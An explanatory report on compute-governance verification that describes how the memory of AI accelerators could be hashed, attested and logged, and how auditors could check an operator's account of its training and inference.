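# Trusted logging of AI accelerator memory: hashed snapshots, sampled attestation and region logs

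## What an accelerator's memory holds and what an auditor needs from it

AI companies train and run large models on accelerators, chips specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nearly everything an accelerator works on passes through the memory beside it, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the input data and the intermediate results, so a trustworthy record of that memory is evidence of how its operator used the chip. Researchers have proposed keeping such records so that a regulator or a rival state could check an operator's account of its AI work without seeing the models and data themselves. Some proposals hash the whole memory at random times, some sign statements about random samples of traffic and computation, and others log only selected memory regions and instructions. Most are still designs, with prototypes of some parts.

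### The chip, its memory and its host

An accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. An ordinary server processor, the host, loads programs onto the accelerator and feeds it data. The host has its own memory, which is large but slower for the accelerator to reach. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* documentation, four chips of Google's newest tensor processing unit (TPU) share one host, and engineers can move some of a computation's data into host memory to free up HBM. HBM is therefore the main place to look for a model, but some of it may be in host memory.

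The overhead of monitoring this memory depends on the hardware. The running example here is a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with 192 GB of HBM that the chip reads at 8 TB/s, a 64 GB/s link to its host, and a 50 GB/s network link.

| | Per accelerator | Whole cluster | Shortest time to move 192 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 19.2 PB | |
| HBM read rate | 8 TB/s | 800 PB/s | 24 milliseconds |
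| Link to host, one direction | 64 GB/s | 6.4 PB/s | 3 seconds |
| Network link, one direction | 50 GB/s | 5 PB/s | 3.84 seconds |

The example combines round numbers from different products, but each is within seven percent of the value for NVIDIA's B200 graphics processing unit (GPU). NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB of memory and 64 TB/s of bandwidth for the eight GPUs in its DGX B200 server, or 180 GB and 8 TB/s each. The server has one 400-gigabit network card per GPU, which provides 50 GB/s. Lenovo Press gives a slightly lower memory bandwidth for the same GPU, 7.7 TB/s, and 128 GB/s for the host link. The 128 GB/s counts both directions, since NVIDIA describes the same generation of link as carrying 64 GB/s each way. The 192 GB comes from Google's Ironwood chip, which has a memory bandwidth of about 7.4 TB/s.

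It is also one generation old. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, now in full production, has 288 GB of memory and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth. The cluster's size is realistic. It would take 12,500 B200 servers, drawing up to 179 megawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, enough for eight clusters of this size.

### What fills the memory

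In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, compute how the error would change if each weight moved a little (the gradient), and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so engineers split the weights into shards and place one on each chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a weight shard as a list of millions or billions of values that changes after every gradient step, so at any moment the chip holds an up-to-date result of the training run.

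The weights are a small part of the total. A common recipe stores each weight in two bytes and each gradient in two more. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, needs another twelve bytes per weight for three four-byte values, which are a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. At sixteen bytes per weight, an accelerator responsible for six billion weights would hold 12 GB of weights, 12 GB of gradients and 72 GB of optimizer state, which together fill half of its 192 GB. Some recipes use less memory and divide it in different proportions. Much of the remaining space goes to activations, the intermediate outputs of the model's layers, which the chip keeps until it computes the gradients. Their size depends on how much data the chip handles at once, and engineers can reduce it by discarding activations and recomputing them later.

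These contents change at very different speeds. Weights and optimizer state change slightly once per step, which in a large run often lasts several seconds or more. Gradients build up over the second half of the computation, and then the next step's gradients replace them. Activations may be replaced many times within one step, because the chips usually work through a batch in small portions. Two snapshots a second apart could easily contain identical weights and entirely different activations.

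Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is simpler. The weights stay fixed for as long as the operator serves that model, which may be weeks. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Most of what remains is the key-value cache, which stores what the model has already computed about each token (word or piece of a word) in every conversation in progress, so that it need not compute it again. For a model with 80 layers, each keeping eight pairs of 128-number vectors per token at two bytes a number, the cache needs

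2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte per token. The 50 GB or so left beside the weights then has room for some 150,000 tokens, shared among all the users of that chip. To produce the next token for each of them, the chip reads through the weights and the cache, which takes up to 24 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. The cache can therefore grow about forty times a second while the 140 GB beside it doesn't change at all.

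The weights are the easiest part of memory for an auditor to recognise because they are large, long-lasting and specific to one model. Activations and caches hold traces of the data the model processed, and most of those traces disappear within seconds or minutes.

### What the auditor is trying to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two names from computer security for the parties to an audit. The Prover operates the accelerators and wants to show that it followed the rules. The Verifier checks the Prover's claims. The Prover could be a company and the Verifier its government, or both could be states bound by a treaty, perhaps with an international body doing the checking.

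Shavit also assumes that the Prover is a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it expects to go on looking compliant. Such a Prover might forge records or tamper with chips if it thought nobody would notice, but it won't refuse an inspection, because refusal would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. The Prover also has reason to distrust the Verifier, which could steal the model if it could read the accelerator's memory. Model weights and algorithms are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the Verifier needs evidence that it can check without receiving the memory's contents.

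Shavit's reason for inspecting the memory is that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime look the same from outside the building. Both use identical hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

The simplest kind of rule that a memory record could help to check is a limit or reporting duty on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Lenovo Press lists 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for a B200 at a precision common in training. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, the example cluster of 100,000 would pass the threshold in about 31 hours. The paper finds that the European, American and British approaches all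 rely on compute figures that developers report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

Other rules concern the model or its training. A state that has promised its partners access to a particular model may have to show that it is answering them with that model and not a weaker substitute. A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely, and the Verifier would then need to know whether the model on the servers is the one that was tested. Or a rule might bar certain training data, such as code for exploiting security holes, or cap the share of training that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). A memory record can't settle any of these questions alone, but it establishes facts that the Prover's account must match. Baker and colleagues leave open the separate problem of whether the rule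 itself captures what policymakers care about.

In all these cases the Verifier faces two separate questions: whether the Prover's declarations are true, and whether it ran any workloads it didn't declare. Suppose a Prover honestly declares 90 percent of the example cluster's work and omits the rest. Every claim it makes will survive checking, but the remaining 10,000 accelerators, at the same 40 percent efficiency, will pass 10²⁵ operations in 13 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual remedy as compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the Verifier checks the entries, and the Prover then has to argue that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

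Baker and colleagues treat both questions as part of a larger scheme. An accurate declaration may still describe something forbidden, so somebody must also check the declared models, data and code against the rules. A state may also have undeclared data centres, where no recorder is running. Memory logs don't help find these, so that work falls to supply-chain tracking and intelligence services. A careful cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting that method.

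Governments want such evidence because they may pass up an agreement they would otherwise like if they can't tell whether the other side is keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recalls that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the choice of arms-control deals and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. The report rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states tried to implement them at once, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, writing the same year, were similarly hopeful. They outlined six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three relying on people, but expected Provers to be able to get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

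The politics has since moved faster than the engineering. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but neither government has explained how this will work. Data centres look more tractable than weapons, for which Harack and colleagues expect only limited verifiability even after five years of effort. Also in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how far the two countries could cooperate on verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

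### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The Verifier needs to know that the Prover can't change the record afterwards, and the Prover wants to reveal as little as possible. Hashing meets both needs. A hash function turns data of any size, whether one letter or 192 GB, into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. The original data is called the preimage.

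In a simplified example, an accelerator has four blocks of memory, which hold the letters a, b, c and d. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function with 32-byte outputs, the hash of "a" begins with ca97, that of "b" with 3e23, that of "c" with 2e7d and that of "d" with 18ac. On Monday the Prover gives the Verifier the third block's full hash. This hash is a commitment, which fixes what the Prover can reveal later. On Friday the Verifier asks what the third block held, hashes the Prover's answer and compares the result with Monday's hash. The two match if the answer is "c", but not if it is a false answer such as "x".

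In the toy example, the Verifier could hash all 26 letters on Monday evening and find the match without asking the Prover. Real systems have the same problem when the data is this easy to guess, so the Prover mixes in a secret random number before hashing and reveals it together with the data. The danger is small for gigabytes of unpublished weights, because nobody can guess them.

Committing to each block separately would make for a long log. A Merkle tree reduces it to one hash. The Prover joins the hashes of "a" and "b" and hashes the result, does the same with "c" and "d", and then combines the two in the same way to get a single root:

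root = H( H( H(a) ‖ H(b) ) ‖ H( H(c) ‖ H(d) ) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. To prove that the third block held "c", the Prover reveals "c", the hash of "d" and the combined hash of the first pair. The Verifier recomputes the root from these pieces and compares it with the one it received on Monday. It never sees the other three letters. The saving grows with the size of the memory. A 192 GB memory contains 192,000 blocks of one megabyte, but a proof about any one block needs only 18 extra hashes, or 576 bytes.

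A hash identifies the data, but showing who computed it, and when, takes a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a message came from the holder of the private key and hasn't been altered since. An attestation is a device's statement about its own state or what it observed, signed with a protected key. In the toy case, the chip might sign a message containing its serial number, Monday's date, the version of its built-in software and the root. The Verifier then has to trust that nobody has extracted the key and that the software computed the root correctly.

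The hardware that protects the key and the software can be tamper-evident or tamper-proof. Tamper-evident hardware makes it impractical to interfere without leaving traces. Somebody still has to look for the traces, so Baker and colleagues pair it with inspections of randomly chosen devices. Tamper-proof hardware has to defeat the attack, for example with Scher and Thiergart's enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects an intrusion. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI agreements, by analogy with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The assumption of a covert adversary supports this view, because a Prover that cheats only when it expects to look innocent has reason to leave the seals alone. This holds only to the extent that inspections happen and inspectors can recognise a broken seal.

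### Three kinds of record

A snapshot of the whole memory records what one accelerator held at one moment. At random times a recorder pauses the chip, hashes the contents of HBM and stores the hash where the Prover can't change it. Later the Verifier picks a hash and asks the Prover to account for it. Shavit's proposal, which focuses on the weight shard, is the best known of this kind but is still only a design.

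In sampled attestation, a device observes a computation as it runs, or data as it moves in and out of a chip or a building, and signs statements about a randomly chosen part. The device may be a network tap, which copies or hashes the data passing along a cable, or a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor beside the accelerator. Baker and colleagues describe taps that log a random sample of the data that servers or individual chips exchange. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps that would hash all the traffic crossing the data centre's boundary. An auditor would then randomly choose which hashes the Prover has to back up with the original data. They have specified this system but not built it.

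A region log covers only the parts of memory or of the instruction stream that matter for a rule. It might record only the weights, or the kernels, which are the small programs (one matrix multiplication, for instance) that an accelerator runs one after another. Baker and colleagues' workload certificates are a kind of region log. The Prover's chip signs a certificate that particular code and data produced a particular model, or that a particular model produced a particular output. Developers have released a limited version as open source. A fuller version, which would prevent a Prover from leaving out or deleting an inconvenient certificate, has only been outlined so far.

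## Where the recorder sits and why its records can be believed

All these records come from a recorder, a device or program inside the Prover's own data centre. How far the Verifier can trust the recorder depends mostly on where it sits.

The recorder could be anything from a program on the host to a chip underneath the memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study written for the British research agency ARIA, compares most of these options. The table draws largely on its analysis.

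| Position | What it can read | What the Verifier must trust | How the Prover could deceive it | Works with existing chips? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a protected part of the host | Programs and data that the host sends to the accelerator | The makers of the host processor and the GPU | Break the protection, or run the work without the recorder | Yes | Early versions exist |
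| Firmware on the accelerator | Potentially everything on the chip, including HBM | The accelerator's maker | Make the chip accept altered firmware | Yes, with the maker's help | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Network card or plug-in device | Traffic that passes through it, and HBM on request | The device, plus every component that handles its requests | Answer its requests with false data | Yes | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
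| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Everything entering or leaving the enclosure, and possibly HBM | The processor's design and factory, and the enclosure | Open the enclosure unnoticed, or plant a flaw in the design | Only as an add-on | 2–4 years as an easy add-on, 3.7–7.9 built in |
| Chiplet under the HBM stack | All traffic to and from that stack | The chiplet's design and factory, and its bond to the memory | Plant a flaw in the chiplet, or keep data on the main chip | No | No separate estimate; custom HBM bases due around 2027 |

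### Software on the host, and what a GPU signs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, even its operating system, can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor attests to the program's hash, so an outsider can check which program is running. A recorder program in the host's TEE would log whatever the host sends to the accelerator.

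In early 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records so that developers could show how they had trained a model. In EQTY's scheme, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, keys in the host processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs any code or data that the host loads later. If the host starts a training program and feeds it a thousand files, the record will hold the program's hash and a thousand file hashes, all tied to one machine. It will contain nothing about the weights that training produces in HBM, so an auditor would have to repeat the training to learn them.

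The GPU's own attestation is narrower still. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the host's TEE to the GPU. The GPU uses a key unique to that chip to sign hashes of its firmware (its built-in software) and a description of its security settings, and the customer compares these with values that NVIDIA publishes. A match indicates that the GPU is genuine and that it started in its protected mode with approved firmware. The signature doesn't cover the contents of HBM while the chip is running.

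Attestation could still support a memory record indirectly. If the Verifier knows exactly which firmware is running, and has checked that this firmware hashes HBM correctly, it has reason to believe the hashes. But somebody would have to write that firmware, and NVIDIA would have to sign it.

In April 2025 NVIDIA's confidential computing was an early release that worked on one server at a time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would protect work spread over several GPUs. NVIDIA now advertises this feature for whole racks of Rubin GPUs. Commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) have known weaknesses that an owner with physical access to the machine could exploit, and in 2025 NVIDIA did not claim that its version would withstand sophisticated tampering.

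Petrie and Aarne think this may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide from its own staff and government a large effort to defeat the system. Between states, they would use it only as a stopgap, backed by tamper seals, extra sensors and intelligence work. A more basic limit is that a TEE record covers only the work that went through the recorder. It makes an account of that work hard to falsify, but the Prover can run other software on the same machines without recording it.

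### Firmware, network cards and plug-in devices

Moving the recorder onto the accelerator lets it observe much more. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for housekeeping, and one of them has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers, which manage reads and writes to HBM. In principle, a firmware update could make that processor hash HBM at random times, without any new hardware.

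Such an update needs the manufacturer's cooperation, because chips with secure boot refuse to start firmware that doesn't carry the manufacturer's signature. This check protects against the Prover, though physical interference can sometimes defeat it. It also means that everyone has to trust the manufacturer. If an American company had written the recorder for a closed American chip, a Chinese inspector would have little way to confirm what the recorder did. Petrie and Aarne accept that auditing firmware on a proprietary chip may be harder than auditing a processor built for the purpose.

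Third parties can build plug-in devices. NVIDIA lets other companies' hardware use direct memory access, which allows one device to read another's memory without going through the host processor. A network card could therefore hash HBM as well as the traffic that passes through it. A card in a spare server slot could also hash HBM. The trays in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks have eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not be using all of them. Replacing the network card is also realistic, since Amazon already fits its own in these racks.

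To hash HBM, a card has to request the data, and both the request and the answer travel through components that the Verifier may have no reason to trust. A sophisticated Prover could alter one of these components to return a harmless model's weights in place of the real ones, and the card would then sign a correct hash of false data. Petrie and Aarne raise the same concern about the small management module that already monitors power use in many servers. The module is easy to replace and might be able to read HBM, but the accelerator's working data doesn't flow through it.

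Traffic that physically passes through a network card is harder to fake, but much of the traffic between accelerators never reaches the card. Within a 72-GPU rack, the accelerators exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink, which bypasses the network cards, so a job that fits in one rack could produce very little network traffic.

An external recorder also conflicts with confidential computing, which blocks direct memory access by third-party devices in the version that Petrie and Aarne examined. This protects the Prover's model from snooping, but it would block the recorder too. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to relax the restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

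### Guarantee processors and their enclosures

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the subject of both reports, are designed to avoid relying on the accelerator to report on itself. A guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator, and a sealed enclosure surrounds them both. The Verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box, because the guarantee processor has handled everything that went in and came out.

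Encryption prevents the Prover from using undeclared connections to get around the guarantee processors. Before a job starts, the Prover declares which accelerators will communicate with each other. Each guarantee processor then makes a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends it only to the declared recipients, so an undeclared accelerator connected to the same cable can't read the data it receives. This gives the guarantee processors a reliable picture of the whole cluster, which matters because a single chip may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

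The closer this checkpoint is to the accelerator's core, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne give rough figures for NVIDIA's H100, a GPU released in 2022. Its HBM moves about 3 TB/s, its links to neighbouring GPUs 0.9 TB/s and its link towards the wider network 0.128 TB/s. Encrypting and authenticating all of this traffic would take the equivalent of about 11 percent of the chip's computing power at the memory, 3 percent at the neighbour links and half a percent at the network. This difference is a strong argument for starting with the network card. The figures for encryption and authentication are order-of-magnitude estimates for a system that has not been built. The flexHEG prototype they mention measures the accelerator's power draw, not its memory or traffic.

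The guarantee processor also needs a dependable clock and its own source of random numbers. Random snapshots lose most of their value if the Prover can predict when they will happen. Petrie and Aarne say the processor would ideally also be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units they count on a Blackwell GPU. For the B200, that would be about 12 trillion operations a second, a demanding target for a processor that is supposed to be small and simple enough to audit.

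A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the device only has to verify what happened. If it has to enforce a rule, such as refusing to run a training job above some size, the enclosure must disable the accelerator when somebody breaks in. Otherwise, a Prover who no longer cares about looking innocent could bypass the guarantee processor.

One kind of enclosure derives the signing key from its own physical properties, such as the electrical behaviour of a conductive mesh in its walls. The device doesn't store the key permanently, but measures the mesh and recomputes the key when needed. An intruder who cuts the mesh changes the measurement, so the device can no longer recompute the key. The intruder then has a working accelerator but can't sign false records in its name. However, the device has to hold the key briefly each time it signs, and an attacker might read it then.

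Good enclosures already exist for small security modules. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating in the American government's scheme. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did extract a key from an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably get through the best current enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists protection against well-resourced attackers, including states, among the problems that still need research. Petrie and Aarne can't say what an attack would cost per device, which matters because hiding a large training run would mean opening thousands of enclosures, while stealing a model may require opening only one.

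An accelerator is much harder to seal than a security module. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Accelerators also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. At the same rate, the example cluster of 100,000 would have about 54 interruptions a day. Most wouldn't require opening an enclosure, but some would, and each time an inspector would have to be there or the Prover could tamper with the hardware.

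A larger enclosure with spare accelerators inside would need to be opened less often. Petrie and Aarne think this suits NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, better than Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. At the extreme, the enclosure could be the whole building, with seals and cameras similar to those nuclear inspectors use. That would be quicker to set up than a new chip package, but it has a bigger surface to guard, and a single breach exposes everything inside.

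### A chiplet under the memory stack

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes an HBM stack as 8 or 12 layers of memory on top of a base die, a thin chip that carries signals between the layers and the adjacent processor. In HBM3E, the generation used in the B200, more than a thousand wires connect each stack to the processor through an interposer, a slab of silicon or other material that lies under both.

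*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the recorder beneath the HBM stacks as an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small chip that shares a package with others. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and sign statements about the work the accelerator had done. These statements could be based on snapshots, the GPU's instructions, or checks of randomly chosen computations and data transfers. Because leading accelerators all use HBM, one design might serve several makers' chips. Petrie presented the proposal at a workshop on AI governance and did not report a prototype.

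Petrie's boldest claim is that the Verifier wouldn't have to trust any other component, including the main processor die. The claim rests on the Verifier's position. A network card has to request the contents of memory from the accelerator, and a doctored accelerator can return false data. A chiplet under the memory can read the data directly, because all data moving to and from the processor passes through it, including any weights from HBM that the processor computes with.

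This independence has limits. Accelerators have some fast memory on the main die, and data that stays there never reaches HBM. That memory is far too small for a large model's weights, but it can hold intermediate results. The processor could also encrypt data before storing it, in which case the chiplet would record the encrypted version and the Prover would have to explain it later. Observing traffic also doesn't reveal what the processor did with the data, which is presumably why Petrie includes checks on the computation itself. An accelerator with eight stacks would need eight chiplets, each handling about 1 TB/s in the running example, and someone would have to combine their records to reconstruct one weight shard.

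Petrie also claims that the chiplet would inherently resist physical tampering because of how it is integrated. A chip buried under a stack of memory is hard to reach, but ordinary commercial workshops can evidently separate memory from its processor. Patel and colleagues report that a re-export network was helping buyers in China desolder HBM from GPU packages and reuse it to get around American export controls. Those buyers remove whole stacks and have no reason to hide the damage. Reaching a chiplet without leaving a trace would be much harder. Still, the design's resistance to tampering would need testing before a treaty relied on it, and I expect inspectors would want seals as well.

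Memory makers are turning the base die into a place where such a chiplet could go. In HBM3E, the base die only passes signals through, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. With HBM4, the current generation, manufacturers began making it with the processes they use for processors. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung still limits its standard base die to basic data and testing functions but offers far more on custom ones. The industry is moving the memory controller there, and Samsung expects to have silicon left over for sensors, self-tests and small processors. Samsung names heat and limited area as the main obstacles to adding processors. A recorder would face the same obstacles, and Samsung didn't list it among the functions.

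Custom base dies should become more widely available around 2027 with HBM4E, the next version. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* describes two ways of building them. The easier one keeps the standard connection to the processor and adds custom circuits behind it. This would suit a guarantee chiplet well because the accelerator's designer wouldn't have to change anything. The other moves the memory controller into the base die and replaces the standard connection with a private one. Tom's Hardware's *Micron teams up with TSMC to deliver HBM4E, targeted for 2027* reports that Micron will also sell custom base dies to customers who pay extra. So a government or a large buyer could soon order one with hashing circuits and a signing key, if it could persuade a memory maker and an accelerator designer to cooperate.

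NVIDIA has taken the second route with NVHBM, a base die that contains the memory controller and is offered to companies designing their own accelerators. A recorder built into this die could probably read memory at any time, without waiting for the processor to fetch anything. But Weng (2026), in *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, interprets the product as NVIDIA's attempt to extend its hold from GPUs to the memory of other companies' chips. If that succeeds, NVIDIA, the leading GPU designer, will also control the part that Petrie wanted to make independent of accelerator designers, and private connections will make it harder for one chiplet to fit every accelerator. Samsung plans in the longer term to bond the memory layers directly to the processor, which would leave no obvious place for an independent chip between them.

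The monitor could instead go in the interposer. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, object that a security chiplet may come from a compromised factory and can only check the traffic that reaches it. Factories can make interposers with much older technology, so a government could have them made somewhere it trusts. In a 64-core processor system, the researchers' monitoring circuits slowed programs by about 4 percent on average. The circuits block forbidden memory accesses but don't keep a record, and the researchers didn't test them at the data rates of an AI accelerator. Their objection about the factory applies fully to a chiplet that handles everything going in and out of its stack, but the one about partial traffic has little force there.

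### How soon monitored chips could replace the rest

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs, which they call a rough guess because NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from Epoch AI, for the new generation to displace the old one in frontier AI development. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would finish between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. A chiplet under HBM would presumably take about as long, since it also has to ship with new accelerators.

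The second period depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA's installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, the chips in use when a new generation goes on sale make up about 11 percent of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9. If growth slows, the old chips remain important for longer. They also keep working after they become too few or too slow for the most advanced models. The example cluster of 100,000 B200s could still pass the European threshold in 31 hours, however many newer chips existed elsewhere. Under a rule with a fixed compute limit, the Verifier would therefore have to count or monitor the old accelerators too.

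Retrofits and firmware could arrive within two to four years, but only if they are straightforward to fit to current hardware and workloads. Petrie and Aarne call this their main uncertainty. They aimed for large-scale readiness by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

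### Whether both sides must trust the same chip

Cankaya and colleagues reject the assumption that both sides can trust a guarantee processor, and they intend their system to work without any mutually trusted processor. Experience in arms control supports them. Researchers spent some three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both rely on to verify nuclear treaties, and got no further than very simple circuits. Chips have also become harder to inspect. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, without adding a component or moving a wire, which is very difficult to detect even with an electron microscope. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that states may help design the devices that will monitor them, and could introduce subtle flaws that are hard to guard against.

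Alternatively, each side can bring its own device. Both devices receive the same data and hash it, and the two sides compare the results. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware, because a false hash from one device won't match the other's.

Supporters of a shared chip reply that its design can be public, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest programmable chips, whose function the user sets after manufacture, so a saboteur in the factory can't tell which part of the silicon will do the sensitive work. Or each accelerator could have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority's result, although Petrie and Aarne note that every extra processor gives someone another way to sabotage the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues would also have all the parties monitor the supply chain.

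Tamper evidence strengthens this reply against the covert adversary that Shavit assumes. A few doctored chips would do little to hide a large training run, and doctoring thousands would give inspectors many chances to find one. Tamper evidence helps less against flaws present in every chip from the start, because there is no broken seal to find. Open designs and scans are the only defence against such flaws, and the sabotage research suggests that scans can miss them.

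For memory records, the two sides can't have both separate recorders and independence from the accelerator. Separate recorders are easy on a cable, where a passive splitter can give each side a copy of the same signal. Two plug-in cards, one from each side, could likewise read the same HBM and compare hashes, but both would depend on the accelerator to return the true contents, so matching hashes would prove only that the cards had received the same data. The chiplet avoids that problem by sitting in the data's path, but only one chip fits under each stack, so both sides would have to trust it. Rival states that can't agree on such a chip will probably have to rely on traffic records and treat direct memory reads as supporting evidence. They would still need seals, cameras and inspectors, because a Prover could otherwise run a cable around the recorders.

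## Hashing a snapshot of the whole memory

The two sides could choose firmware, a plug-in card or a chiplet as the recorder that reads HBM. The simplest record it could make is one hash of the memory's entire contents at one moment. No complete recorder of this kind exists yet, but researchers have built and measured most of its parts for other purposes.

### Shavit's protocol

The idea comes from Shavit, who worked it out for firmware running on the accelerator.

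1. At every clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip. When this happens, the chip briefly stops work.
2. The chip sends a copy of the relevant memory to its host, which saves it in long-term storage that the Prover controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same memory.
4. The firmware puts the hash where the Prover can't change it. This is either permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or a server that the Verifier trusts. If it is a server, the chip signs the hash and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work.
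5. Later, the Verifier picks a hash and asks for its preimage. The Prover retrieves the saved copy, which must give the same hash.

The hash makes it safe for the Prover to keep the large, secret copy, because a Prover that alters or loses the copy can't answer the Verifier's question. The chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges the hash, so the Prover can't quietly drop an unwelcome hash before it leaves the building. But a round trip to a server abroad could take a tenth of a second, several times longer than reading the whole memory. Storing the hash on the chip avoids this delay and also works in a data centre with no outside connection.

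Shavit's protocol copies and hashes only the regions that hold the weights. Different programs put their weights in different places, so a recorder that logs only the weights has to find them first, and the Prover could mislead it about where they are. Hashing the whole memory avoids this problem and leaves nowhere in HBM to hide a second model. But it also means handling more data. In the earlier training example, the weights took up 12 GB of the chip's 192 GB, so a full snapshot involves sixteen times as much data.

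The firmware needs unusual powers to interrupt the chip, read all its memory and run code on its main processor. Hashing has low overhead only with that processor's help. The chip also has to reject older firmware that lacks the recorder. A Prover could still delay installing the new version until shortly before an inspection, so Shavit suggests chips may have to attest to the update well in advance. NVIDIA has already used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of logging weights on the chip as medium and expect it to take one to five years. They think it is probably worth attempting on existing chips too.

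### Random timing and a frozen memory

The interrupt has to come without warning, because a Prover that knew when the next snapshot was due could replace the real weights with harmless ones just beforehand. The weights and optimizer state in the training example come to 84 GB, and the link to the host carries 64 GB/s in each direction, so the chip could send out the real data and load a decoy of the same size in about 1.3 seconds.

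Giving every clock cycle the same chance of triggering a snapshot also means that nobody can use the timing of a chip's past snapshots to predict its next one. To average one snapshot every ten days, a chip running at two billion cycles a second would need a chance of about 6 in 10¹⁶ per cycle. If the firmware instead picked one random moment in each ten-day period, a chip sampled on the second day would be free of checks for the next eight.

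The memory must not change while the recorder reads it, because reading takes time. Suppose a memory has four blocks that hold a, b, c and d, and a training step changes them to e, f, g and h. If the step takes effect when the recorder is halfway through, the hash will cover a, b, g and h, a combination that the memory never held. An honest Prover might then be unable to produce a matching preimage, so a mismatch would no longer be good evidence of cheating. A dishonest Prover could also exploit the delay by moving a hidden model from a region that the recorder hasn't read yet to one that it has.

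Freezing a GPU is harder than pausing an ordinary program. As Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *ParallelGPUOS*, the usual method is to stop sending new kernels to the GPU, wait for the running ones to finish, and then copy the memory. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes a tool that uses locks to suspend the GPU's tasks, so that the host's part of the snapshot matches the GPU's. The companies MemVerge and Modal use it in production. Such tools save enough of a GPU's state for a job to resume after a crash or on another machine. But in an audit, the Prover operates the machine and therefore controls these tools.

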